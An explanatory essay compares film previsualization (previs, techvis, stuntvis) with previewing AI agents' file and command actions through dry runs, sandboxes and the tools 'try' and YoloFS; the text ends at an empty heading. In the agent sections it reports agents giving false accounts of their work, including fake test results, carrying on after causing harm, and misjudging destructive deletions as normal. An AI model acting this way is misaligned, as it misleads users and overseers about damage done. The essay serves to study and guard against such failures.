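# Previewing an AI agent's actions before they run for real, compared with film previsualization

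## What a preview is in film and for an AI agent

A preview is a simulated or rehearsed run of a planned shot or action, made before the real one. Film crews preview difficult shots because a day of shooting costs far more than a day of computer modelling. Engineers preview some of the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, because it may be impossible to recover a deleted file or recall a sent email. The live run is the real shoot, or the agent's action on the real system. A preview's usefulness depends on how closely the live run resembles it.

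For Guillermo del Toro's film *Pacific Rim*, artists at the effects company Mr. X used the art department's plans to build the sets as 3D models, then tried out the storyboarded shots in them. Craig Calvert, who led the work, recalls in Computer Graphics World's *Orchestrators of the Dream* (2013) that the tests exposed problems, such as a shot that needed the camera far higher than the stage allowed. The artists could then suggest a new layout to the art department or, if no layout would work, show the storyboard team the limits of the stage.

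For an agent, the equivalent may be a single command. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a script, written by a language model, that is supposed to find the folder it is in and delete the contents. When the script is called from certain paths, the first step fails, and the script deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Lamprou and colleagues built *try*, a Linux tool that lets the script read the real files but puts its changes in a temporary folder. *Try* then lists /home (users' personal files) and /etc (system settings) as deleted, while both are still intact on the real disk, and prompts for confirmation before applying the changes.

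### Previs and its relatives

In film, previs, short for previsualization, is a rough version of a scene that artists make before shooting, today usually in 3D animation. The Previsualization Society, formed in 2009, defines it as a collaborative process for exploring creative ideas, planning technical solutions and communicating a shared vision (reproduced in Altman, 2012, *Creating blueprints with previs*).

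Previs shows the intended finished shot. Techvis, or technical visualization, is used to plan how to film it, with measured sets, lenses and equipment. It represents cameras, dollies, cranes and lighting, among other things, according to Kadner's *Techvis* (2022). *What is Techvis?*, by the previs company The Third Floor, says techvis is typically used to work out how fast and how high the camera has to travel and how large a green screen the shot requires.

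Stuntvis is a preview of stunt action. Stunt teams often have no access to the final location, so they film the fight in a rehearsal space and edit it together with placeholder effects (Failes, 2018, *Stuntvis Amps Up the Action*). The term originally meant only these filmed rehearsals, but a newer form adds performers' recorded movements and computed physics (Unreal Engine, 2019). In postvis, a related technique, artists lay temporary effects over the footage after the shoot to check it against the plan. Strictly speaking, postvis is a comparison with the live run, not a preview of it.

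The oldest of these techniques is the storyboard. *Storyboards*, an entry on Disney's D23 site, credits the idea to the Disney storyman Webb Smith, who pinned sketches in order on four-by-eight-foot boards in the early 1930s. Makers of live-action films later adopted it for action sequences. Drawings do not move, so effects crews also filmed cheap models. In *A Little History on Previsualization*, the visual effects supervisor Michael Fink remembers foam-core cut-outs, paper dolls and crew members running through the frame with airplanes on sticks. American Cinematographer reported that two artists planned the forest bike chase in *Return of the Jedi* (1983) by hanging toy figures from rods over a tabletop forest and shooting a version with a hundred cuts in about a week.

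Previs moved to computers gradually. In 1978 Fink saw a colleague print wireframe views of spaceship models on a dot-matrix printer, but he dates usable digital previs to the early 1990s. On *Batman Returns* his crew had eleven days for ten set-ups with miniatures and no time for second takes, so a programmer animated the action and camera moves in advance. David Dozoretz, who made previs for *Mission: Impossible* (1996), told Altman that to his knowledge no one had done it for a major film sequence before. Previs for the pod race in *Star Wars: Episode I* followed.

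### Agents, actions and the ways to preview them

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works. The language model receives a task and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them, for instance to edit a file or run a command. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Each executed request is an action, and one session can run to hundreds of rounds. Many actions affect more than the user's own files. *Atomix* (2026), for example, mentions agents that fill in web forms, send emails and call outside services.

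An action's effect depends on the state of the system, meaning everything about the system that an action can depend on or change, such as files, records and permissions. Even a small difference in the surrounding conditions can matter. The clean-up script, for example, has the same text on every call, but it can tidy a folder or empty a disk depending on the path.

A dry run is a mode in which a tool reports what it would change without changing it. The mode has to be built into each tool, and many tools lack one. The standard Unix command *find*, for example, can delete the files it locates but has no dry run. A sandbox is an isolated copy of a real system, or a stand-in for one, in which the action really executes. (Makers of coding agents also use the word more loosely, for any restriction on the files that a command can reach.) *Try* combines the two approaches by executing the command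 for real inside the private view and listing the effects, which the user can then discard. A world model is trained to predict the result of an action without executing it, so it can preview steps that nobody could safely execute even once, but its predictions may be wrong.

One reason to use any of these previews is that agents often fail to acknowledge their own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Among the reports of actual harm or a working attack that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. In another 11%, it gave a false account of events, for example by generating fake test results.

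### Three questions for a preview

A preview can help answer whether a plan can be carried out, whether it will cause harm, and whether it is what the person in charge wanted. A good answer to one of these questions is only weak evidence about the others.

Film crews most often use a preview to check whether a shot is feasible. For *Clockstoppers*, Fink and his crew modelled a motorised camera rig and placed it on the virtual set, because the real rig had to fit into very tiny spaces. An agent's user also checks feasibility when testing whether a program still builds after an edit.

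Film previews can also help prevent harm. According to Computer Graphics World, previs of the seaport battle in *Iron Man 3* served mainly to establish which sets the production had to build for filming and for the actors' safety. Guy Norris, who coordinated the stunts on *Mad Max: Fury Road* and helped develop stuntvis systems, had good reason to care about safety because he had broken a leg performing on an earlier film, as fxguide's *Visual Disruptors Podcast 3* recounts.

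It is harder to tell from a preview whether the result is what someone wanted. While preparing *Logan*, the director James Mangold rejected a previs in which the hero's limousine drives in circles to avoid capture, and then another in which it simply backs out of the compound. He did not believe the first and found the second too slick, according to *From Script to Previs and, Sometimes, Vice Versa* (Failes, 2018), so neither objection was about danger or feasibility.

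An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows the same problem with an agent. They built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They then gave the coding agent Claude Code eleven tasks in which a routine-looking command did hidden damage. After each command, the agent saw a summary of the files created, changed and deleted. In eight tasks it recognised the damage and undid it. In the other three it saw the changes but judged them normal. In one of these, the command copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but took it for ordinary deployment. YoloFS had recorded the effects correctly, but the summary could not include the user's intention, so the changes still had to wait for the user to accept them.

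### Why the live run differs

The fidelity gap is the difference between what the preview shows and what happens in the live run. When the preview serves as a safety check, the gap can cause a missed hazard, where the preview shows a harmful action as safe, or a false alarm, where it shows a harmless action as harmful. The gap has five main sources, and several can affect the same preview.

A preview may start from a different state than the real run. Failes reports that the stunt team of *Deadpool 2* worked out the fights in a gymnasium or similar space, with pads and boxes in place of the real set. A tester who calls the clean-up script from a harmless path sees it empty one folder, as intended. If the live call then comes from a path that breaks the script, the result is a missed hazard, even though the preview was accurate for the conditions in which it ran.

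Even from the right starting point, the real system may respond differently than it did in the preview. In the *Logan* previs, the limousine ended up tangled in a fence, but on the day of the shoot the fence fell over, and the crew had to cable the car to stop it from driving through. A sandbox can likewise block test suites and builds that would run normally outside it. In the experiment with hidden damage, Zhong and colleagues also tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It tried each command in its sandbox, ran into a restriction and asked the user for permission to run the command outside. A user who agreed would have approved effects that nobody had yet seen.

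A preview's record can leave out some effects. The toy version of the *Return of the Jedi* chase was in black and white. Richard Edlund, one of the film's effects supervisors, warned in American Cinematographer that viewers need longer to recognise things in colour, so shots timed to such a preview usually had to grow by 20% to 50%. *Try* mainly tracks changes to files, and it leaves the network on unless the user disables it. If a script uploads a password during the preview, the password has really been uploaded, and declining to apply the file changes will not bring it back. YoloFS partly addresses this problem by asking the user before a command reads sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone.

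The performer may also behave differently after the preview. Animated figures do whatever the animator decides. For *A Wrinkle in Time*, once the director had approved the animated flight of three children on a creature's back, the previs team had to translate it into movements that the robot arms on set could achieve. An agent can change its behaviour for less visible reasons. In 28 of the 290 reports, the harness dropped an instruction from the text available to the model when it condensed a long session. An agent that obeys a rule throughout a short rehearsal may therefore no longer have access to that rule hours into the real task. This matters most when the agent has to repeat the task for the live run, and less when the user accepts changes the agent has already made, as in YoloFS.

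Finally, the world can change between the preview and the live run. The *Logan* production lost the location for which the artists had prepared the whole chase. When it found another, they reworked the entire sequence on a digital version of the new site. An agent's preview may go out of date within seconds. *Atomix* describes several agents working on shared resources, and agents that begin a step before the results of the previous one have been confirmed. If one agent previews a change to a customer's record and another agent edits the record a moment later, the first agent's preview is stale because it was made from a state that no longer exists.

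### Planning a shot and permitting an action

Previs mostly helps people design a shot and agree on it. In Computer Graphics World's *Planning Process*, a contributor lists the questions it answers, none of which concern safety: whether the story works, whether the action is exciting enough, whether everyone accepts the goal, whether the production can afford the sequence, and how to shoot it. Film-makers also expect to depart from the previs. Ava DuVernay, the director of *A Wrinkle in Time*, asked for an unfinished, cartoon-like look, which showed the crew that the plan was still open to change.

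Fink notes that directors show previs to studios to get budgets approved, sometimes for tens of millions of dollars. But the studio is approving only the spending, and a crew still has to stage the shot and can adjust it on the day.

An agent's preview often ends in a request for permission to act. Agents also ask for permission without a preview, and those requests work badly. When a harness asks the user to approve the command "python3 setup.py", the user sees a routine line of text, but a yes authorises whatever code the script contains. People also tire of answering. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Showing the user a command's effects gives a far better basis for a decision, but if the list of effects is incomplete or out of date, the user can approve damage that the preview didn't show, and there may be no equivalent of the film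 crew with its cable. Among the reports of harm or attack that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of the data.

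## How film crews check a shot before shooting it

A thirty-second shot from the last season of *Game of Thrones* went through nearly every kind of check that film crews use. In one continuous take, the sea captain Euron Greyjoy watches a dragon burn his fleet, orders his men to fire a giant crossbow at it, and goes overboard as the flames reach his ship. The crew filmed the actor and several stunt performers on a stage with green screens, then had to combine that footage with real fire, half-scale explosions and a computer-animated dragon. The shot's planners, from The Third Floor, explained how they did it in befores & afters' *Simulcams, LEDs for eyelines and previs'd flamethrowers* (2019).

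### From rough previs to postvis

The crossbow was twice as big as in an earlier season, so the team first had to find a way to mount it on the ship, which meant moving masts and altering the ship's structure. Artists then made a rough animation of the action, and the director, Miguel Sapochnik, tried several arrangements of the actors before approving one. At this stage, the shot goes back to the artists if the director dislikes the action or if the set cannot move as the animation requires.

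Even a rough version needs some real measurements. Previs artists often receive blueprints if the production is going to build the set, and they may ask for a survey if the place already exists (Wong, *Previsualization*, 2012). Ron Frankel, president of the previs company Proof, says his artists model everything to scale, to within a quarter of an inch on small sets and a foot on large ones (quoted in McLean, *Problem Solving With Previs*). Crews also use measurements from the previs on set. After Sapochnik approved the shot, The Third Floor calculated how high the platforms had to be and where to put them on the stage for all the season's crossbow shots.

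The techvis came next, with diagrams showing the dimensions of a platform for the camera crane and the crane's position relative to the crossbow. The team also used the previs to find the angle from which to film each explosion. Kadner notes that heads of department have to agree on such a plan. Any of them can therefore send it back if their equipment or people cannot do what it requires.

The actor had to follow the dragon with his eyes through about 200 degrees and react at the right moments, so the team lined the stage walls with more than 200 metres of LED strips and programmed them to light up along the animated flight path. Failes (2020) reports in *How Previs Has Gone Real-Time* that the crane's path also came from the previs. The cinematographer, Fabian Wagner, still wanted to operate the camera head by hand during the programmed move, to make the framing less orderly.

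This shot needed only a stage, but for an outdoor scene the crew also has to check the location. Sometimes previs helps them choose it. The director of *Prince Caspian* found the proposed locations for the final battle too small, so an artist worked out a suitable size in the previs and gave the location scouts a list of requirements. On other productions, the location is fixed and the crew has to fit the equipment into it. Vanja Černjul, a cinematographer on *House of the Dragon*, had to film in a large open space with nowhere to hide a crane. He used scans of the location to place the planned shots, then looked for positions where the crane wouldn't appear in any of them, according to VFX Voice's *The Future of Cinematography* (2026).

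Stunt rehearsals test what people and vehicles can physically do. The stunt coordinator usually leads them, and the director comments on the footage. For the speeder chase in *Solo*, stunt drivers tried different manoeuvres in test versions of the vehicles on an empty stretch of tarmac, the film's effects supervisor told Failes. On Euron's ship, the main difficulty was space, because the performers shared a small platform with a moving crossbow while the camera filmed them closely. The Third Floor worked with the stunt team on the framing and choreography, and the performers timed their reactions to the LEDs. If someone cannot reach a position safely or in time, the coordinator has to ask for a different move, even if the animated version looks good.

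By the day of the shoot, the crew had settled the dragon's movements but was still changing the camera's. A system called simulcam laid the dragon and the exploding ships over the live camera picture, so the operator could frame things that were not on the stage. The director and cinematographer could compare a take with the plan while everyone was still in place to shoot it again.

Before the effects crew shot the fire, Kaya Jabar of The Third Floor joined the crane footage to a separate shot of Euron being pulled away on wires. The crew used this provisional version, a form of postvis, as a guide. They flew a flamethrower along the dragon's path on a suspended camera system, first testing the view with the flame off. McLean points out that when postvis shows that footage won't work, the crew may still have time to reshoot before the production takes down the sets.

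### Why a previs camera needs limits

The camera in a previs is only a viewpoint. For each frame, the software stores its position, direction and angle of view, and draws what would be visible from there. The camera has no body or weight, so it can pass through walls and cross the set in an instant. The artist changes the lens by typing a number. In *Operating the Virtual Camera*, an article about the animated film *Inside Out*, Habib likens this to having any size of crane every day and getting the perfect angle without bulldozing the set. An animated film can keep that freedom through to the finished shot, but a live-action crew has to put a real camera in the same place.

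An impossible camera move can also look natural. Wong describes how artists often add small random movements to the camera so that it seems to be held by someone walking or running. This shake makes the shot more convincing but no easier to film.

Techvis puts the limits back. The artist replaces the bare viewpoint with models of the actual camera and crane, treats the walls as solid, and uses only lenses that the cinematographer will have on set. Framestore's *What is Tech-Visualisation?* describes the aim as reducing the risk of "physically implausible virtual choices". Many of the checks are simple arithmetic. For an ordinary lens, the width of the scene that fits in the frame is

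frame width = sensor width × distance ÷ focal length

A camera with a sensor 24.9 mm wide and a 35 mm lens captures a width of 24.9 × 10 ÷ 35 = 7.1 m at a distance of 10 m. A 24 mm lens captures 10.4 m from the same spot. If the green screen behind the actors is 8 m wide and 10 m from the camera, it fills the frame with the 35 mm lens, but the 24 mm lens also captures more than a metre of bare stage on each side. To capture 10.4 m with the 35 mm lens, the crew would have to move the camera back to 14.6 m from the screen. If the stage has only 12 m of room, a previs camera at that distance would be beyond the wall, and the crew couldn't film the shot from there.

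Speed is just as easy to check. A camera move of 12 m in 1.5 seconds needs an average speed of 8 m/s. Suppose the crane cannot exceed 3 m/s. The move then takes at least 4 seconds, and longer in practice because the crane has to start and stop. If it speeds up and slows down at 3 m/s², it spends a second on each and covers 3 m in total. The remaining 9 m take another 3 seconds, so the whole move takes 5 seconds.

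The director can let the shot run longer or shorten the path. The crew can also slow the action and the camera together, then speed up the footage afterwards, if the actors can perform convincingly in slow motion.

Some effects make the speed problem worse. In *Ant-Man and the Wasp*, one character had to appear smaller than another in the same shot, so the crew filmed the two separately and combined them. A techvis artist told Failes that for a character at half the normal size, the camera had to be twice as far away and move twice as fast. A comfortable move of 2 m/s for the full-sized actor becomes 4 m/s for the small one, which is too fast for the crane in the example. The camera heights and distances also had to be accurate to within a fraction of an inch for the two pieces of film to match.

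### Problems that crews found in time

In *I Am Legend*, Will Smith's character flees creatures that avoid sunlight, so the production needed to know where shadows would fall. It wanted to film in Manhattan streets where shadows would creep across the roadway. Ron Frankel worked on location in New York and helped with shadow studies, which he told McLean came down to the time of day and the architecture. The date, time and latitude give the sun's height and direction, and the length of a shadow is the building's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A 60 m building casts a 60 m shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a shadow of about 104 m when it is at 30 degrees. If the shadow reaches the far pavement too early, the crew needs another street or another hour.

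On *Constantine*, Frankel had to plan a scene of Keanu Reeves's character running down a ruined freeway in hell. The previs helped the crew map out the action and decide how many real cars the set needed, where to put the camera platforms and how the visual effects would fit into the shot. Frankel says they did not want to spend effort making things that would end up at the edge of the frame. Using the formula for frame width saves money here, because the crew doesn't have to find and place cars that would fall outside the frame.

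Jess Brown of Stargate Studios told Computer Graphics World that, for a scene with actors hanging on wires, she used previs to find out how tall the stage had to be, how much of a prop set to build, and where a camera would fit. In the same article, the previs supervisor Duane Floch recalls several rounds of techvis for a swimming-pool scene in *Passengers* where gravity fails. The plans included the water crane, the stunt rigs, and the underwater positions of the actress and the camera. He says her safety depended on every department understanding what each shot required. A diagram could help them understand this, but it could not establish that a rig would hold.

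For *Sinners*, the director, Ryan Coogler, wanted a musical sequence to look like a single take, but the crew was shooting on IMAX film with cameras that weigh 65 pounds and use up a roll in minutes (Pennington, 2025). The techvis showed where the length of a roll would force a join between two takes, and the team tested whether an operator could carry out the moves with a Steadicam, a stabilising rig worn on the body (Unreal Engine, *Real-time storytelling*, 2026). The team made 50 versions of the previs and held weekend rehearsals. According to creativetechorbit's interview *'Sinners' VFX*, by the time of the shoot they knew all five joins and the one passage that would be fully digital, so Coogler could concentrate on the performances.

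Almost all of these accounts come from people who make previews or companies that sell the tools, and these sources naturally remember the problems they caught. The accounts are good evidence that measured previews can expose problems with space, light and equipment, but they don't show how many problems the same crews missed.

### How much detail is enough

A preview can look crude and still be accurate about what the crew needs to know, such as how fast a car can take a corner. For the races in *Ford v Ferrari*, the artists at Halon Entertainment gave the previs a flat, drawn look so that it would cut together well with storyboards. But they built the Le Mans track meticulously and used the real race and cornering speeds, which let them supply detailed techvis afterwards, as Failes reports.

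Crews first settle what they need to learn from the preview. To judge the story, an artist can use simple models and leave out lighting, effects and the characters' finer movements, as Wong often does to save time. Some directors Floch has worked with asked for no facial expressions because they found them distracting. To judge whether a crane fits, the artist needs accurate dimensions but no facial expressions. Techvis therefore often uses plainer models than previs, according to Unreal Engine's *What is virtual production?*, while stuntvis needs high accuracy to keep the performers safe.

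Each kind of accuracy has a drawback. Accurate geometry requires plans or a survey, and the artists have to update the model when the set changes. For lighting, artists can paint light and shadow permanently into the model's surfaces, which looks better but, as Henderson (2022) warns in *VES Handbook*, makes it hard or impossible to adjust the lights quickly. Heavy models and effects also slow the software down, which matters most when a director wants to try out changes on the spot.

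A crew still has to light the real set after previewing the lighting in detail. The cinematographer Catherine Goldschmidt previewed the lighting for *3 Body Problem* in a game engine, and people asked her whether she could now skip lighting the real set in advance. She told VFX Voice that she absolutely could not, because her team still had to set the brightness and colour of the lamps on the set.

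Accurate physics takes research and testing, which is worth the effort when the movement itself is in doubt. An artist can preview a character walking to a door by sliding a figure across the floor. But to usefully predict where a car will land after jumping over a barrier, the preview has to account for the car's speed and weight and the slope of the ramp.

Some scenes don't need previs. *First Look*, a 2009 article by Daniel Frankel, quotes the head of The Third Floor as saying that modelling one complex action scene could cost as little as $5,000, and a whole effects-heavy film up to $2 million. The director Eric Brevig used previs extensively on *Journey to the Center of the Earth*, but saw little sense in using it for two people talking at a table, where storyboards are cheaper and usually adequate.

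### *Gravity*: previs that ran the equipment

A preview can also supply instructions for machines on set. In motion control, a computer moves the camera along a stored path, so the crew can film the move the artists animated. *House of the Dragon* used a robotic camera this way to film actors on a mechanical dragon's back. A crew member told befores & afters (2024) that without it everything would have been "an estimation".

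Alfonso Cuarón's *Gravity* (2013) depended on such equipment for most of its shots. The film follows two astronauts adrift in orbit, often in takes that last many minutes. Tipping actors more than 45 degrees to make them appear to float puts a visible strain on their faces, so the effects supervisor, Tim Webber of Framestore, kept them nearly upright and moved the camera and the light around them. On screen, an actor who turns clockwise in front of a still camera looks the same as a still actor in front of a camera turning anticlockwise, as long as the background and the light turn with the camera. To light the actors, the crew built a box about 20 feet high and lined it with LED panels that displayed moving images of the Earth or the space station.

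Rough previs would have been useless for *Gravity*. Webber explained in Studio Daily's *Framestore's Timothy Webber Describes a Film Set Like No Other* (2013) that in zero gravity the exact way a hand grabs something can change where an astronaut ends up much later in the shot. Framestore gave its animators physics lessons, and they studied NASA footage. The team also simulated the tether between the two astronauts, so an artist could steer George Clooney's jet pack with a joystick and watch Sandra Bullock's character bounce around behind him. The results surprised the team, and the animators used them as a guide, though seldom directly. The previs took about nine months, according to Digital Media World's article *Gravity*.

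Once Cuarón had approved the action, the cinematographer, Emmanuel Lubezki, designed the lighting on the computer. The animation supervisor, Max Solomon, told Computer Graphics World that the techvis began two months before the shoot was due to start (*Gravitational Pull*, 2013). Before sending Cuarón's camera moves to the robots, which are normally used to build cars, the team restaged each move within the robots' limits, using their specifications and a model of how they could move.

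Those limits were tight. Seymour, in *Gravity*, gives the camera robot's speed as 4 m/s and the length of its track as 10.8 m. Solomon says the camera could not move fast enough, so the crew filmed at half speed and corrected the timing later. In the earlier example, half speed would reduce the 8 m/s camera move to 4 m/s, just within the robot's range. But the 12 m path would still be longer than the track, so the robot's arm would have to cover the other 1.2 m.

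Before each shot, Webber, Cuarón and the actors talked through the previs and agreed how far they could depart from it, for instance if a line of dialogue ran long. Some moments allowed no departure, and Bullock had to put her hand at an exact point in the air at an exact time. After every take, Cuarón, Lubezki and Webber each had to say whether it worked. Webber found this one of the hardest parts of the job because most of the scene existed only on the computer.

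Such precise planning made late changes slow. When Cuarón asked for the space shuttle to be upside down in the opening sequence, the work took another two months, because any altered section of a continuous take has to match what surrounds it. The robots could follow a planned path very closely, but the actors had been free to vary their timing. After the shoot, Framestore's artists rebuilt the previs around the new footage, adjusted the timing and reanimated the astronauts' bodies to fit Bullock's and Clooney's performances.

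## How well film previews have predicted the shoot

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares previs with the finished shots across many scenes. There is better data on how often productions use previs. Stephen Follows, who writes about film-industry data, checked the credits of 8,095 live-action films that reached North American cinemas between 2000 and 2019. The share with a credit for previs or postvis rose from 3.6% to 13.6%, and most films costing more than $100 million have had one since the mid-2000s. The credits don't show whether the shoots went as planned, though studios presumably keep paying for previs because they find it useful.

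The remaining evidence is practitioners' stories, many of them from people who sell previs. These practitioners rarely say how closely the shoot had to match the preview to count as a success. The finished film doesn't show how accurate the preview was either, because crews correct much of what goes wrong during the shoot.

In *Logan*, for example, the previs matched the finished film but mispredicted how a real fence would behave. James Mangold had been mocking films in which cars burst through fences, when a real car would probably get caught. Failes reports that the previs supervisor, Clint Reagan, took this literally and animated a limousine getting caught. Mangold liked the idea, the script changed to include it, and the artists designed the rest of the chase around it. In the finished film, as in the previs, the limousine sticks on the fence and then drives on with a piece of it attached.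 Anyone comparing the two would call the preview accurate, but during the shoot the fence fell over and the crew had to hold the car back with a cable.

### Space, timing and physics

Ron Frankel of Proof told Below the Line that previs helps a production plan a sequence "with a remarkable degree of accuracy". His example is from *Minority Report*, which he worked on while at Pixel Liberation Front. Steven Spielberg wanted a camera to travel over several apartments, filming the people inside from above. The crew feared that this would require an expensive custom-built system. The key grip, who heads the crew that rigs the camera equipment, suggested a Technocrane, a telescopic camera crane. Frankel's team and the grips worked out how to rig it and where to put the supports for its tracks. The grips received the animation on videotape, began rehearsing on the stage a couple of days before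 the shoot, and got the shot in three takes.

The plan was clearly right on the main point, that an existing crane could do the job. It's harder to say how accurate the animation was, because the grips had practised with the real crane and could have corrected any errors before the first take.

For the motorcycle chase in *The Matrix Reloaded*, the directors brought the previs artists to the set to mark where the motorcycle and the camera motorcycle should drive. The riders had to weave between cars and trucks that existed only on the computer. If riders follow marks taken from the previs, the footage will resemble it. The resemblance shows that the route was drivable, but not that the artists could have predicted what the riders would do without the marks.

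Previs still has its best record with space and equipment. An artist can copy a set's measurements from the plans and a crane's from its specifications, and these stay the same unless someone changes the set or the crane.

Timing is less reliable because much of it depends on people. According to Daniel Frankel, Todd Phillips commissioned previs for two small sequences of *Due Date* because the timing was so tough. Phillips found it useful for coordinating stunt scenes with moving cars and praised it for letting the stunt team know what he was talking about, but he doesn't say whether the cars took as long as the animation showed. Richard Edlund's estimate of how much longer shots timed to a black-and-white preview had to be is one of the few figures for a previs error. An editor can easily allow for an error that always runs in the same direction. The actors' timing on *Gravity* was harder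 to allow for because it varied even with robots controlling the camera.

Physics is even harder to preview. Jess Brown of Stargate Studios told Computer Graphics World that when a director brings storyboards of a car chase to the special-effects crew, the crew wants to know how fast the cars will go, how many times they should roll and how far the jump is, and that each answer needs its own technical solution. In the same article, Ron Frankel says that Proof's scenes obey "the appropriate laws of physics – whether real or fantastic". But a viewer can't tell from the picture which laws the artist used, or whether anyone calculated the movement.

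Small errors also grow in a way that they don't in a floor plan. If a wall is 10 cm out of place in the model, the camera operator has 10 cm less room. For a car that leaves a ramp and lands at the same height, ignoring air resistance,

distance = speed² × sin(2 × ramp angle) ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From a 15-degree ramp at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car flies 20.4 m. At 22 m/s it flies 24.7 m. A driver who is 10% too fast therefore lands more than 4 m beyond the planned spot, even if the artist did the calculation perfectly.

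### Weather, performance and cost

A crew can calculate the sun's position for any date, as the planners of *I Am Legend* did for their shadow studies, but it can't know months ahead whether it will rain. On *Resident Evil: The Final Chapter*, unexpected rain led the director to replace a planned fight scene with a motorcycle stunt, and the performer, Olivia Jackson, lost an arm as a result. This account comes from Stewarts, the law firm that represented her.

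Some interrupted shoots leave no footage to compare with the previs. The pandemic stopped filming on the seventh-season finale of *The Blacklist* when the studio had little more than half the episode. In *Previs*, Ron Frankel (2022) recalls that Proof gave its animation the look of a graphic novel, and that it aired on national television within a few weeks in place of the missing scenes.

Previs artists hardly try to predict performance. They can show where an actor should stand and when to look up, but the animated figure doesn't interpret its lines as an actor would. Brown hopes that the footage will look "strikingly similar" to the previs, but adds that one can never discount what people discover on set. She is talking about good surprises. These still count as departures from the preview, even though a director who keeps one has judged it better than what the previs showed.

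Claims about cost savings are the hardest to check. Chris Edwards, who runs The Third Floor, told Daniel Frankel that a cheap model of a complex action scene could prevent hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars of waste if it revealed bad camera angles or lighting. That may well be true of some scenes, but measuring the saving would require knowing what the same shoot would have cost without previs, and productions don't film a scene both ways to compare. Comparing different films doesn't help much, because expensive films with many effects are also the ones that use previs most. Nelson McCormick, who directed a $20 million remake of *The Stepfather*, saw little need for previs because only two of his scenes had big stunts involving several departments. Brown, who sells previs, says she wouldn't go so far as to call it an insurance policy.

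The preview can also run over schedule. In 2000, Ron Frankel was part of an attempt to previs all of David Fincher's *Panic Room* before shooting began. It should have been a good candidate, with five characters in one townhouse over a single night and only a handful of visual effects. But the work was detailed, each change could take Frankel from a few minutes to a day or more, and the team ran out of time.

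### Does an early previs bind the crew?

A film-maker writing for RedShark News says he can be bolder on set when he knows the framework of a scene, though others complain that planning in such detail kills spontaneity. Previs companies tend to answer that their work is a draft, and some productions treat it as one. For *Ant-Man and the Wasp*, the artists tried different versions of a car chase, and the ones the film-makers liked shaped the script. The chase grew from a small sequence early in the story into the centre of the climax.

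The complaint also has a practical basis, because other people start to build on a previs as soon as the director approves it. Riggers place supports, builders leave out the parts of the set that the camera won't see, and programmers store the camera's path. Editors rely on it too. Jon Favreau cut *Iron Man 2* with previs standing in for unfinished effects, which he said let him edit as if nearly everything had been shot. The finished effect then has to fit the edited scene, or the editor has to cut the scene again. The slow late changes on *Gravity* are the extreme case.

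A previs becomes fixed at different times for different departments. A director can still change an actor's expression on the day of the shoot, when it may be too late to move the crane. Directors also differ in temperament. A film-maker told Hu, Brudy and colleagues (*PrevizWhiz*, 2026) that some insist on a strict match between preview and footage, while others are relaxed about it.

### Realistic pictures from AI

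When previs looks rough, as Ava DuVernay's cartoon-like previs does, viewers can tell that the plan is unfinished. Image and video generators remove that cue because they can make a first idea look like a finished film.

Early generators were poor at camera placement, the part of previs that matters most for planning. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted in *CinePreGen* that text-driven tools struggled with it, partly because exact positions and movements are hard to describe in words. Several research systems have since combined a generator with a 3D scene. In PrevizWhiz, built by Hu and colleagues, the user arranges simple figures, props and cameras in a rough 3D set, and an AI model redraws the view in the chosen style. A setting controls how closely the picture follows the set. "Strict" preserves its colours, style and layout, while "Loose" departs from all three.

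Ten film-makers and animators tried the system on two short scenes. Seven preferred "Faithful", the setting next to "Strict". One preferred "Loose" because the results were "more realistic, with richer details", though that setting follows the 3D layout least. A wall or doorway in such a picture may not be where it is on the set, so the crew can't take measurements from it. Another participant expected the polished versions to do better with funders than "3D dolls". Hu and colleagues warn that generated movements and emotions that stray from the plan could mislead collaborators or clients. None of the participants shot the scenes afterward, so the study can't show how often this would happen.

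*Mind-of-Director* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write a script, furnish a virtual set, place the characters and plan the shots in about 25 minutes. Twelve film-school experts compared its sets with those from an earlier program. The new system got 59% of the votes for visual quality and 88% for physical plausibility, which suggests that two sets can look about equally good even when one is much less physically plausible.

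The camera results support the same conclusion. When an earlier system planned shots from written descriptions of the set, 13.7% of the camera paths ran through an object. Nan and colleagues reduced this to 2.1% with a system in which two models propose and criticise each shot. The system then tests the chosen path for collisions in a game engine and sends failures back for correction. Without the debate and the correction loop, the figure was 9.6%, so much of the improvement came from those steps. But the objects were virtual, the system only approximates physical contact between people and things, and nobody tried the plans on a real stage, where a path that avoids every object may still be too fast for the camera crane.

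Researchers often measure something other than how well a preview predicts the shoot. *CineVision* (2025), for example, reports that a system for directors and cinematographers reduced mental effort and sped up revisions. Those results are a good reason to use such a tool in planning meetings, but they aren't evidence about whether the shot will work.

An AI preview can be more useful when it looks less finished. Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Cinematography*, deal with generators that change the camera's path after the shoot. If the new path passes behind an actor whom the crew filmed only from the front, the generator invents the actor's back, and nothing in the resulting video marks it as invented. Their program therefore checks the new path before generating anything. It turns the recorded take into a cloud of 3D points, places the new camera among them, and tests three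 things:

- whether the original camera saw each surface from a similar angle
- whether it recorded the surface in enough detail for the new framing
- whether it caught the performer from a suitable angle at that exact moment

The program marks missing surfaces with red hatching and tints surfaces that have too little detail. It reports "unknown" where it has no depth information. The check takes milliseconds, so the crew can run it while the set is still standing and film a missing wall. They can't recover a missing moment of acting this way, because another take would be a different performance.

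Seven film-makers tried the program, and none was willing to let the model invent the performer's part. One edited the camera path 25 times to keep a generated wall mostly out of view. Another pointed out the main weakness, that a crew has to guess during the shoot which camera moves the editor will want. Tran and colleagues also say that the program identifies what the footage lacks but doesn't predict how convincing the generated replacement will be.

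### Stunts and accidents

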